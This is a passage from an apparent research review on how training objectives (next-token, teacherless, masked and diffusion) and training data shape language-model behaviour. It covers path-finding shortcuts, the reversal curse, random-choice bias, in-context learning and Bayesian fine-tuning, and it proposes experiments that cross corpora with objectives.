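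The network still hasn't learned the first step, which requires chaining several backward lookups with feedback only on the final result. One wrong lookup makes the answer no better than a guess, so a partly correct method does not lower the loss. Five lookups with ten candidate operations each would give 100,000 combinations. Before the shortcut took over, each later point could have helped the network learn one of the lookups.

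Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small Transformer and a Mamba model from scratch, and fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 Large. They trained each model on 200,000 examples of a given type of graph and tested it on graphs with the same shape but new labels. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large got the whole path right. Path lengths include the centre.

| Graph | Random choice of path | Next-token training | Teacherless training | Next-token training, path reversed |
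|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 points | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary next-token training, none of the three networks did better on new graphs than choosing a path at random. To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first step. On graphs with up to ten paths, the models followed the path from that step to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Given the correct first step, the small Transformer remained accurate even on paths of 40 points, so accumulated errors did not explain the failure.

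Frequency in the training text can't easily explain this failure. The models trained on 200,000 examples of exactly this task, and the labels were random, so no point was systematically more common than another. Bachmann and Nagarajan contrast this failure with McCoy and colleagues' argument that performance depends on how often a task appeared in training.

Teacherless training replaces the correct earlier points with a meaningless placeholder, so the network has to predict the whole path from the prompt. This removes the shortcut, and GPT-2 Large then solved several types of graph almost perfectly. It learned the points nearest the goal first, which suggests it worked backwards. But the Mamba model scored 0% on every graph, and the small Transformer succeeded only on the easiest one. In most cases the networks couldn't fit even the training examples. GPT-2 Large was larger than the small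 Transformer and also pretrained, so the experiment doesn't show which advantage mattered.

The other remedy kept next-token prediction but reversed the answer, so the models wrote the path from the goal back to the centre. All three then scored at least 96% on every graph with up to ten paths. The failure therefore depends on the order of the text as well as the objective.

The loss is lower for the right solution. With five paths, an even guess at the first step gives a loss of log 5, or about 1.6, while a confident correct choice gives a loss near zero. Training still fails to find the right solution, which is a different problem from the bias towards probable text that McCoy and colleagues trace to what next-token training rewards.

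In a further test, GPT-2 Large was trained on only the first step and still did no better than chance. The later points had therefore only stopped helping the model learn the first step, and had not made that step harder to learn.

A model's design does not determine its training objective. Wyatt and colleagues list Mamba among the designs that avoid next-token prediction, but it failed in the same way as the Transformers when it was trained on next tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They found a milder version in three-digit addition, where teacherless training needed fewer examples than the standard method. Reversing the digits of the sum worked slightly better than teacherless training.

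### Tasks with many right answers

Unlike the path-finding task, a request for a random number or a new poem has many right answers. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four small tasks that require varied answers. In sibling discovery, each of five parents has 500 children. Each training example names two children and then their shared parent, and the model has to produce new examples. In triangle discovery, it has to name three points that are all linked to one another in a graph it learned during training. In the two construction tasks, it has to write a shuffled list of links that, when reordered, form a single circle or a single line, depending on the task.

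The score is the share of outputs that are valid, new and different from one another. If a model gives eight outputs and two meet all three conditions, it scores 25%.

The easiest way to solve sibling discovery is to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children, even though the parent comes last in the text. This requires learning only 2,500 links. But in next-token training, the network is given both children before it predicts the parent, so it can identify the parent they share. It then has to learn to predict the second child from the first, which means learning which children go together. There are about 1.25 million ordered pairs, and the training set contained 50,000 examples.

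Nagarajan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with either the next-token objective alone or a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. The mixture raised the model's score on all four tasks, by a factor of nearly five on the two discovery tasks, even though they had chosen the learning rate to suit next-token training. They also compared a 90-million-parameter diffusion model with an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The diffusion model consistently scored higher, by a factor of up to five. Teacherless training gave the small GPT-2 model little or no benefit.

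The next-token models lost points mainly by repeating training examples. The small diffusion model repeated fewer than they did on the discovery tasks but slightly more on the construction tasks. In one test, the multi-token model reproduced the training examples perfectly when the prompt contained cues it had seen with them, so the multi-token objective did not help merely by limiting what a network could memorise.

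Putting the parent first improved next-token training's score on sibling discovery, as the explanation predicts, but the score remained far below that of mixed training on the original order. In the other three tasks, no point naturally comes first, so reordering is not an easy fix. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap between objectives to narrow with more data. Next-token training learns these tasks inefficiently, whereas it fails outright on the star graph.

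The benefit was also much smaller on a more realistic task, summarizing news articles. On one set of articles, only the larger GPT-2 models trained with the multi-token objective wrote slightly more varied summaries at a given level of quality, and the effect was not always noticeable on another set.

We can infer little about random numbers from these results. Nagarajan and colleagues exclude tasks such as naming a random celebrity, because such tasks require no planning. Choosing a number from 1 to 10 seems similar, especially when the answer is a single token, so that no later tokens can provide a shortcut. The models also trained on evenly drawn examples of the same tasks they were tested on, so the tasks were not off-distribution.

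### Training with random prefixes

Nagarajan and colleagues also tried adding randomness at the input, instead of relying only on random sampling at the output. They put a string of random letters, ten by default and unrelated to the example, before each training example, and gave the trained model a new string with every request.

Models trained this way gave varied and valid answers even at temperature 0, when the prefix was the only source of variation. Longer prefixes worked better. Without prefixes, the Gemma models scored almost nothing even with ordinary random sampling, because they kept producing the same outputs. These models had to learn during training how to turn the letters into answers, unlike a finished model that applies a stated rule to a supplied random number.

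Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a prefix may help the model choose one plan before it writes, instead of weighing many at every token. They do not yet understand why arbitrary letters have this effect. Part of the advantage for GPT-2 came from a standard setting that limited sampling to the 50 most likely tokens. Prefixes did not help the diffusion models, and nobody knows whether the method works on realistic text. Still, the prefixes made next-token models' answers more varied without changing the loss, so that loss does not always lead to a narrow range of answers.

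### Facts learned in one direction

A model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, a model may learn that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* but fail to name her when asked who directed it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was an early attempt to attribute part of the problem to the objective. Next-token training on "A is B" teaches a network to predict B after A, but not A after B. He et al. suggested a similar cause for the effect of name order on questions about spouses and siblings.

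*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares models trained on artificial facts with different objectives. The training text included many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn to reverse a relation, but included the test facts in only one direction. In the largest set, next-token models saw 39,800 of the 40,000 possible statements and scored close to zero on the remaining 200.

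| Facts | Next-token training | Masked training | Next-token training with a blanked copy | A never a prediction target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial entities | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the blanked-copy method, the network receives a copy of the sentence with some words hidden and then predicts the full sentence from left to right. When A is hidden, the network receives B before it predicts A. The method keeps the next-token loss but changes the text, so it is as much a change of data as a change of objective. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid A, the models no longer had to recover A from B, and their reverse accuracy fell to zero (last column).

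The differences between methods are harder to interpret. For the nonsense words and celebrities, the masked network was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, while the next-token networks were versions of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The next-token baseline used a base model, but the blanked-copy method used a tuned one. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained the masked and next-token networks from scratch only for the artificial entities.

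Masked training also doesn't seem to give a network one representation of a fact that works in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states that produced B from A with those that produced A from B. The two sets of states remained far apart, as if the network had stored two separate facts. A simple linear test couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from certain other pairs of facts, though a fact and its reverse could still be connected in a more complicated way.

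Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the masked objective alone does not explain the improvement. When A is masked in "A is B", the model learns to recover A from a B on its right. The reverse question puts B on the left, which training never covered.

Their explanation starts from a network with a single attention layer, the part of a Transformer that decides how much each position draws on the others. The contribution of B to the score for A is

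α × Y(A, B).

Here Y is the strength of the stored association from B to A, and α is the attention weight from the blank to B. In many current designs, only α depends on word positions. Training on "A is B" with A hidden therefore strengthens an association that the model can also use to answer the reverse question, if enough attention still goes to B.

Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer networks on pairs of letters in which the lowercase letter always came before its capital. They then tested the reverse order by asking for the lowercase letter after the capital. In sequences of 10 to 40 tokens, a masked diffusion network was right 34% to 56% of the time, while a next-token network was never right. Both were at least 96% accurate in the order they had learned.

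Jeon and colleagues then changed only how the masked network represents position. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with a learned code for each absolute position, 43.1% with RoPE, the relative method common in current models, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to the distance between tokens. Because the data and the objective were the same, the choice of position encoding accounts for the entire difference.

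The larger masked diffusion model LLaDA showed a weaker version of the effect. When Jeon and colleagues trained it further on parent–child facts stated in one direction, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose but stayed below that of the forward answer. This is compatible with the finding that networks store the two directions as separate facts. Masked training can teach both the association from A to B and the one from B to A, and the model can then use the B-to-A association in either word order.

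### What else changes with the objective

Most of these comparisons change more than the objective. A masked network can use the text on both sides of a blank, but an ordinary language model can use only earlier text. Training time can also differ. In one experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, the next-token model scored highest after 10,000 steps and the multi-token model after 40,000. Comparing each model at its best is reasonable, but it means comparing models trained with different amounts of computation.

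*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used a stricter design. It kept the architecture and data pipeline fixed and changed only the order in which the model predicted tokens, left to right (autoregressive) or random (diffusion). It found that diffusion did better when training data were limited. The study was about learning from scarce text, but the same design could be used to test for systematic errors.

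Existing diffusion models are less suitable, partly because some began as next-token models. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, with Dream, which started from the weights of a next-token model, and SDAR, which also has next-token origins and uses diffusion within successive blocks of text. The table shows the share of HumanEval programming problems each model solved when it filled in the tokens it was most confident about first and when it wrote from left to right.

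| Model | Most confident tokens first | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 45.7% | 41.5% |
| Dream 7B | 51.8% | 52.4% |
| SDAR 8B | 75.0% | 79.3% |

Each model's weights were the same in both tests, so the order of generation alone changed the score. Dream's score changed by only one of the test's 164 problems. But LLaDA did better with a flexible order and SDAR did better from left to right, so a comparison between objectives could depend on which order the researchers chose. Diffusion models may also generate text nearly from left to right when the order isn't fixed. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) measures this with a score that equals 1 for a strictly left-to-right order.

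The method of generation matters even more in tests of randomness. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) notes that some of the variation in diffusion output comes from decisions about which tokens to keep and which to blank out again. These decisions can distort how often each outcome appears. Suppose a network correctly gives heads a probability of 60% in each of two independent flips. If the program draws both, keeps the result with the higher probability and draws the other again, heads will make up 72% of the final results instead of 60%.

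### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments tested a masked or diffusion model on generating random numbers, judging probabilities or decoding ciphers, so the decisive comparison for those tasks is missing. The evidence on the objective's effect comes instead from tests of planning, variety and factual recall.

Researchers could test this by training two networks of the same size on the same text, one to predict tokens from left to right and the other to predict masked tokens. They could then ask each network for a random digit and read the probabilities for that token. With only one blank to fill, the order of generation would make no difference. If both networks favoured 7, left-to-right prediction would not be needed to explain the preference. Researchers could also have both networks decode the sentence about the owl, to see whether the masked network also changes "owl"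 to "own".

Even this test would leave part of the dispute open, because both objectives reward a network for matching the text. If both networks wrote "own", the result would fit the frequency account, but it would also fit the argument of McCoy and colleagues, which depends on a network learning the probabilities of text, whether or not it learns them from left to right. To separate those explanations, researchers would need to train a network from the start on the same text but with a different goal, such as decoding messages correctly.

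## Experiments that keep the objective and change the data

Researchers can also train networks with the same objective on different text. If the networks behave differently, the objective alone did not determine the behaviour, though it may still affect what a network learns from the text. If they behave alike, the objective may be the cause, or the researchers may have changed something in the text that doesn't matter for the task.

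Some effects of changing the training text are almost guaranteed. For example, adding more coin flips that land heads to a corpus should make a model produce heads more often on prompts from that corpus. A test is more informative if it measures something the new text does not state explicitly, such as how a network trained only on sums represents a gamble.

Training a new network on an altered corpus lets researchers control everything it learns from, but it takes so much compute that they can usually do this only with small networks. Fine-tuning a trained model on new answers takes less compute and works with larger models, but what the model learned from its original corpus still affects its behaviour.

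### Sums with realistic and uniform numbers

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a 10-million-parameter Transformer only on arithmetic to find out whether human-like patterns of choice could arise without any human text. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.5 × 100, or $50. The value of a delayed payment is the amount multiplied by a discount factor that shrinks with the delay. The training set therefore contained a million sums and differences of such products, for example 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93.

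In the uniform version of this set, fractions between 0 and 1 were equally likely, as were amounts between 0 and 300. In the realistic version, the fractions followed a Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution, which fits the probabilities that English phrases describe. It is U-shaped, with about 60% of fractions below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% in the uniform version. The amounts followed a power law that fits the sizes of debits from British bank accounts, so small amounts were much more common than large ones. Zhu and colleagues also made a damaged copy of each set by removing the answers and randomising the signs.

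The researchers wrote each choice from earlier human experiments as arithmetic, recorded the trained network's internal states for the two options, and fitted a regression from those states to the share of people who chose each option. They did not ask the network itself to choose between gambles. The table shows how much of the variation in human choices the regression explained on held-out data.

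| Training data | Gambles, larger dataset | Gambles, smaller dataset | Delayed payments, larger dataset | Delayed payments, smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic sums | 57.7% | 51.7% | 83.7% | 57.1% |
| Uniform sums | 56.4% | 46.3% | 81.5% | 56.7% |
| Realistic sums, damaged | 38.5% | 33.6% | 68.3% | 55.3% |
| Uniform sums, damaged | 38.5% | 21.9% | 54.0% | 51.1% |
| None | 33.1% | 23.5% | 50.4% | 15.3% |

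Realistic numbers gave a slightly better fit on all four datasets, but the largest gain, 5.4 points, is about the size of its standard error. Removing the correct answers had a much larger effect, lowering the fit by 15 to 28 points on three of the datasets, though by less than 6 on the fourth. In a further test with nine combinations of distributions, the fit on gambles varied only between 55.5% and 57.7%. Realism did not always improve the fit, since the best fit on delayed payments, 85.9%, came from amounts even more skewed than real ones.

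The training numbers had a clearer effect on how the network represented probabilities. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the internal states of the network trained on realistic numbers to a single dimension, probabilities near 50% lay closer together than those near 0 or 100%. This resembles a curve from prospect theory, a standard account of how people distort probabilities when they choose. The curve's shape parameter was 0.58 for the network, compared with published estimates of about 0.6 to 0.7 for people. The network trained on uniform numbers showed less of this distortion. Both networks had the same design and objective, which suggests that the numbers in the training sums caused the difference.

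This is the most direct test of how training data affect the handling of probabilities, but a regression on internal states does not measure behaviour. With the same method, the internal states of Llama 3 70B explained 66% of the variation in human choices on the larger set of gambles, before any check on held-out data, while the probabilities it gave to the two options explained 14%. A network can therefore contain the information needed to predict human choices without choosing as people do. The gambles also state their odds, so choosing between them is a different task from estimating the chance of an event such as rain.

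On new sums with uniform numbers, the network trained on realistic numbers gave the correct answer an average probability of 94%, while the one trained on uniform numbers gave it 83%. This is a problem for the simplest frequency account, because the second network should have done better if accuracy depended only on how often a network had seen similar numbers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that realistic numbers help because similar values keep recurring. Small amounts may also be easier to learn from.

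### Data that teach a network to use its prompt

The idea that recurring items help comes from an earlier experiment on in-context learning. A rare name that appears once in an article tends to appear again soon after, a pattern known as burstiness. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such patterns lead a network to learn from its prompt.

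Chan and colleagues used handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence contained eight images with numerical labels, followed by a ninth image for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In bursty sequences, the ninth image's character also appeared three times earlier with its label, so the network could copy the label from the prompt. A second character also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label would not work. The test used new characters, with labels assigned at random in each sequence, which made memorised labels useless.

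The objective was the same throughout, but the networks learned from the prompt only when the training data were bursty and contained many rare characters. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved this in-context learning and weakened memorisation. In-context learning also improved when the same character could have different labels in different sequences.

Chan and colleagues also drew the characters from Zipf distributions, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank raised to some power. Higher powers, which skew the distribution more, reduced in-context learning. But at a power of about 1, close to that of words in many languages, the same network could both learn from the prompt and remember the labels of common characters, though it never memorised those of rare ones.

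The data were not sufficient either. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks with the same number of parameters on the same sequences, and these networks did not learn from the prompt. The experiment also differs from ordinary language modelling, because the loss covered only the final label and not every item in the sequence. But the result bears on the Bayesian account, because a model that adjusts its predictions to a list of coin flips is learning from its prompt, and the next-token objective may not produce that ability if the corpus lacks the right structure.

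Chan and colleagues noticed that some networks relied less on the prompt as training continued. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites later work on this, including a 2023 paper whose title calls in-context learning "transient" and more recent studies of why it appears and fades. If in-context learning does fade, two networks with the same objective and data could differ in this ability because one had trained for longer.

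### Changing how often verbs appear

Most evidence for the frequency account relies on counts that researchers did not control. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) set the counts themselves. They repeatedly pretrained BERT, a masked language model, on Wikipedia and tested whether it matched verbs to their subjects, as in "the section adds" rather than "the section add". Many of the test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, so BERT could not use meaning to choose the verb form.

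With the original counts, BERT chose the wrong verb form in 2.2% of nonsense sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, the error rate was 62.5%. To test whether frequency caused the difference, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs and put back a chosen number of them. The changes affected less than 1% of the corpus.

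The first experiment kept the singular and plural forms of each verb equally common and varied their count from 1 to 10,000. Errors fell steadily as the count rose. The second experiment fixed the count of the correct form and varied only the count of the competing form. Errors on the correct form rose as the competing form became more common. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the same verbs became harder or easier as their counts changed.

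The two effects seem to have different causes. For rare verbs, a classifier trained on BERT's internal states often failed to identify whether the form was singular or plural, so BERT had probably not learned the distinction for those verbs. When only the competing form became more common, the classifier's accuracy stayed about the same, but BERT still wrote the common form more often. This resembles GPT-4's tendency to write correct letters and then join them into a more familiar word. BERT had also learned something close to a general rule, since its error rate on nonsense sentences was only slightly higher for subject-verb pairs that never appeared together in its training data (17.6%) than for pairs that did (15.6%).

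This frequency effect appears in BERT, a masked model, so it does not require left-to-right prediction. That makes it more likely that a masked network would also turn "owl" into "own". But Wei and colleagues did not train a next-token model on the same altered corpora, so they could not measure whether left-to-right prediction strengthens or weakens the effect.

More recent work has compared larger next-token models trained on full-sized corpora. The Pythia models come in pairs, one trained on the full Pile and the other on a version without duplicate documents. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with people's guesses about the next word in 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Each sentence had at least 100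 responses.

The models trained without duplicates typically ranked people's answers more accurately, and their probabilities followed 5-gram counts less closely. Their closer match to people therefore did not come from a closer match to short-phrase counts. The correlation with 5-gram scores was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the largest, and removing duplicates changed this correlation less in larger models.

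Even the best model, which had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on data without duplicates, had a rank correlation with people's answers of only about 0.48. When three quarters of people gave the same answer, the model typically gave that answer a probability of only about 25%. The evidence that duplicates have an effect is weaker than it looks, because Jacobs and Grobol report a significance test with zero degrees of freedom, which cannot be right as printed. Removing duplicates also shrinks the corpus, so a model trained for the same number of steps sees the remaining documents more often.

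### Training towards even choices

Random choice is a good task for experiments on tuning because researchers know the correct distribution and can put it directly into the training data. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tested tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, Gemma and Llama 2 gave 5 in more than 60% of their answers, while Mistral gave 8 most often. The researchers then trained each model to give all ten numbers equally often.

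Ordinary next-token training raises the probability of one recorded answer at a time. Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the loss over all valid answers at once, weighting each by its desired probability. Ordinary training on a dataset that contained each of the ten valid numbers equally often would give the same average loss, and so the same minimum. Their loss mainly removes the chance variation in which answers the model sees.

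Before training, Gemma's and Llama 2's answers were as spread out as an even choice among about three numbers, and Mistral's were as spread out as an even choice among six or seven. After training, the spread for all three models was close to that of an even choice among ten. The training lasted at most 50 steps and changed fewer than 0.1% of the parameters.

The improvement also carried over to requests outside the training data. A Llama 2 model trained on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100 chose almost evenly from other ranges, such as 1 to 45, when the requests were worded in new ways. Its answers were also much more varied than before training in ranges such as 154 to 204. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on five of six kinds of random choice (first names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested them on the sixth. Answers became more varied for every held-out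 kind, although for countries and fruits they remained much less varied than after direct training.

They also asked a Llama 2 model trained on all six tasks to write 1,000 fictional biographies. The number of people called Evelyn fell from 284 to 11, and the number born in 1985 fell from 764 to 211. But 1985 was still the most common birth year, and 76% of the people were women, down from 97%. The model had become more varied overall without learning an even distribution for each attribute.

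These results show that next-token training, or a loss very close to it, can produce nearly uniform choices when the training targets are uniform, so the objective alone did not cause the original failure. They do not identify the cause, because new targets might correct a bias whether it came from the corpus, post-training or both. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2, a base model, was also far from uniform when it completed a sentence about rolling a 20-sided die, so post-training is not necessary for an uneven distribution.

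### Training on a Bayesian's answers

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) applied a similar approach to updating beliefs. The models had to recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without such training often default to simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

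Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined these models more closely in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user always picks the flight with the highest score, which is a weighted sum of these features with fixed, hidden weights. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for every set of weights, raises the probability of those that fit the user's choices, and recommends the flight with the highest expected score.

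Two copies of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model went through the same fine-tuning procedure with different target answers. One learned to give the flight the user actually preferred, and the other learned to give a Bayesian assistant's recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. On new conversations, the copy trained on the recommendations agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the users' true choices. The original model's agreement was close to the 33% expected by chance.

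This score favours the Bayesian-trained model, because it measures agreement with the assistant that model had learned to imitate. The models' errors are more informative. The Bayesian-trained model's errors followed the assistant's ranking more closely than the other model's did. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model.

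Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read the assistant's probabilities for the hidden weights more accurately from the Bayesian-trained model's internal states than from the other model's. When they transferred the Bayesian-trained model's internal beliefs to the other model, its answers matched the assistant's more often, but still less often than the Bayesian-trained model's did. Training on the Bayesian answers had apparently improved both the model's beliefs about the user and how it used them to make recommendations.

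The result also limits the argument that next-token training on its own leads to Bayesian inference. With unlimited data, a perfect predictor of users' true choices would learn how often users with the same history choose each flight, which is already a Bayesian prediction. In practice, training on true choices left the model further from the Bayesian assistant than training on the assistant's recommendations did. One plausible reason is that true choices are noisy targets, since two users with the same history may choose differently, while the assistant always gives the same recommendation for the same history. Human-written text has not been filtered through an ideal Bayesian model either, so fine-tuning on it might leave a similar gap.

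Models can also become more coherent without a Bayesian teacher to supply the correct probabilities. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, pretrained models on synthetic text and found that the models' beliefs were inconsistent but gradually became more coherent with further training on text the models had generated. Coherence may therefore depend on the training data.

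### Crossing the corpus with the objective

Each of these data effects appeared under one objective, so none of them shows that the objective is irrelevant. To measure how the two causes combine, researchers can cross two corpora with two objectives and train a network for each of the four combinations. Suppose 60% of the coin flips in one corpus are heads and 40% in the other. One objective is next-token prediction, and the other rewards a network for calling unseen flips correctly. A perfectly trained network would then say "heads" this often:

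| Objective | Corpus with 60% heads | Corpus with 40% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 60% | 40% |
| Reward for correct calls | 100% | 0% |

Changing the corpus shifts the rate of heads by 20 percentage points under next-token prediction and by 100 points under the reward. The difference between these two effects, 80 points, is called the interaction. Researchers who used only next-token prediction would miss it and might conclude that the objective does nothing. Averaging over the corpora would also hide the objective's role completely, because both objectives produce heads half the time on average.

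None of the corpus experiments above included a second objective. Zhu and colleagues used only next-token prediction and suggest varying the objective in future work. Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-graph experiment comes close, since the results described earlier cover three of the four combinations of text order and training objective. On the smallest graphs, reversing the text took GPT-2 Large from chance to near-perfect accuracy with next-token training. Teacherless training was already near-perfect on the original order, so reversing the text could add almost nothing. The effect of text order on these graphs must therefore depend on the objective, even without the fourth result. This is partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The task was also path-finding rather than random choice or probability judgment.

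A similar design could test the explanation of cipher errors. Researchers could build two corpora, one in which "own" is 100 times as common as "owl" and one in which the two words are equally common. On each corpus, they would train some networks to predict the next token throughout the text, including the cipher examples, and reward others only for correct decoding. If unequal counts led both kinds of network to decode "owl" as "own", that would support the frequency explanation. If the error appeared only with next-token prediction, the objective would be part of the cause. The networks trained only on decoding would probably make fewer mistakes overall, so researchers would need to compare networks with similar accuracy on other words.

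Each combination would also need several training runs, because results in the toy-language experiment by Reizinger and colleagues varied widely between otherwise identical runs. With only one run per combination, researchers could mistake chance for an interaction. The networks should vary in size too, because the Pythia models relied less on short-phrase counts as they grew. An interaction in a 10-million-parameter network might be much weaker or absent in a model with billions of parameters.
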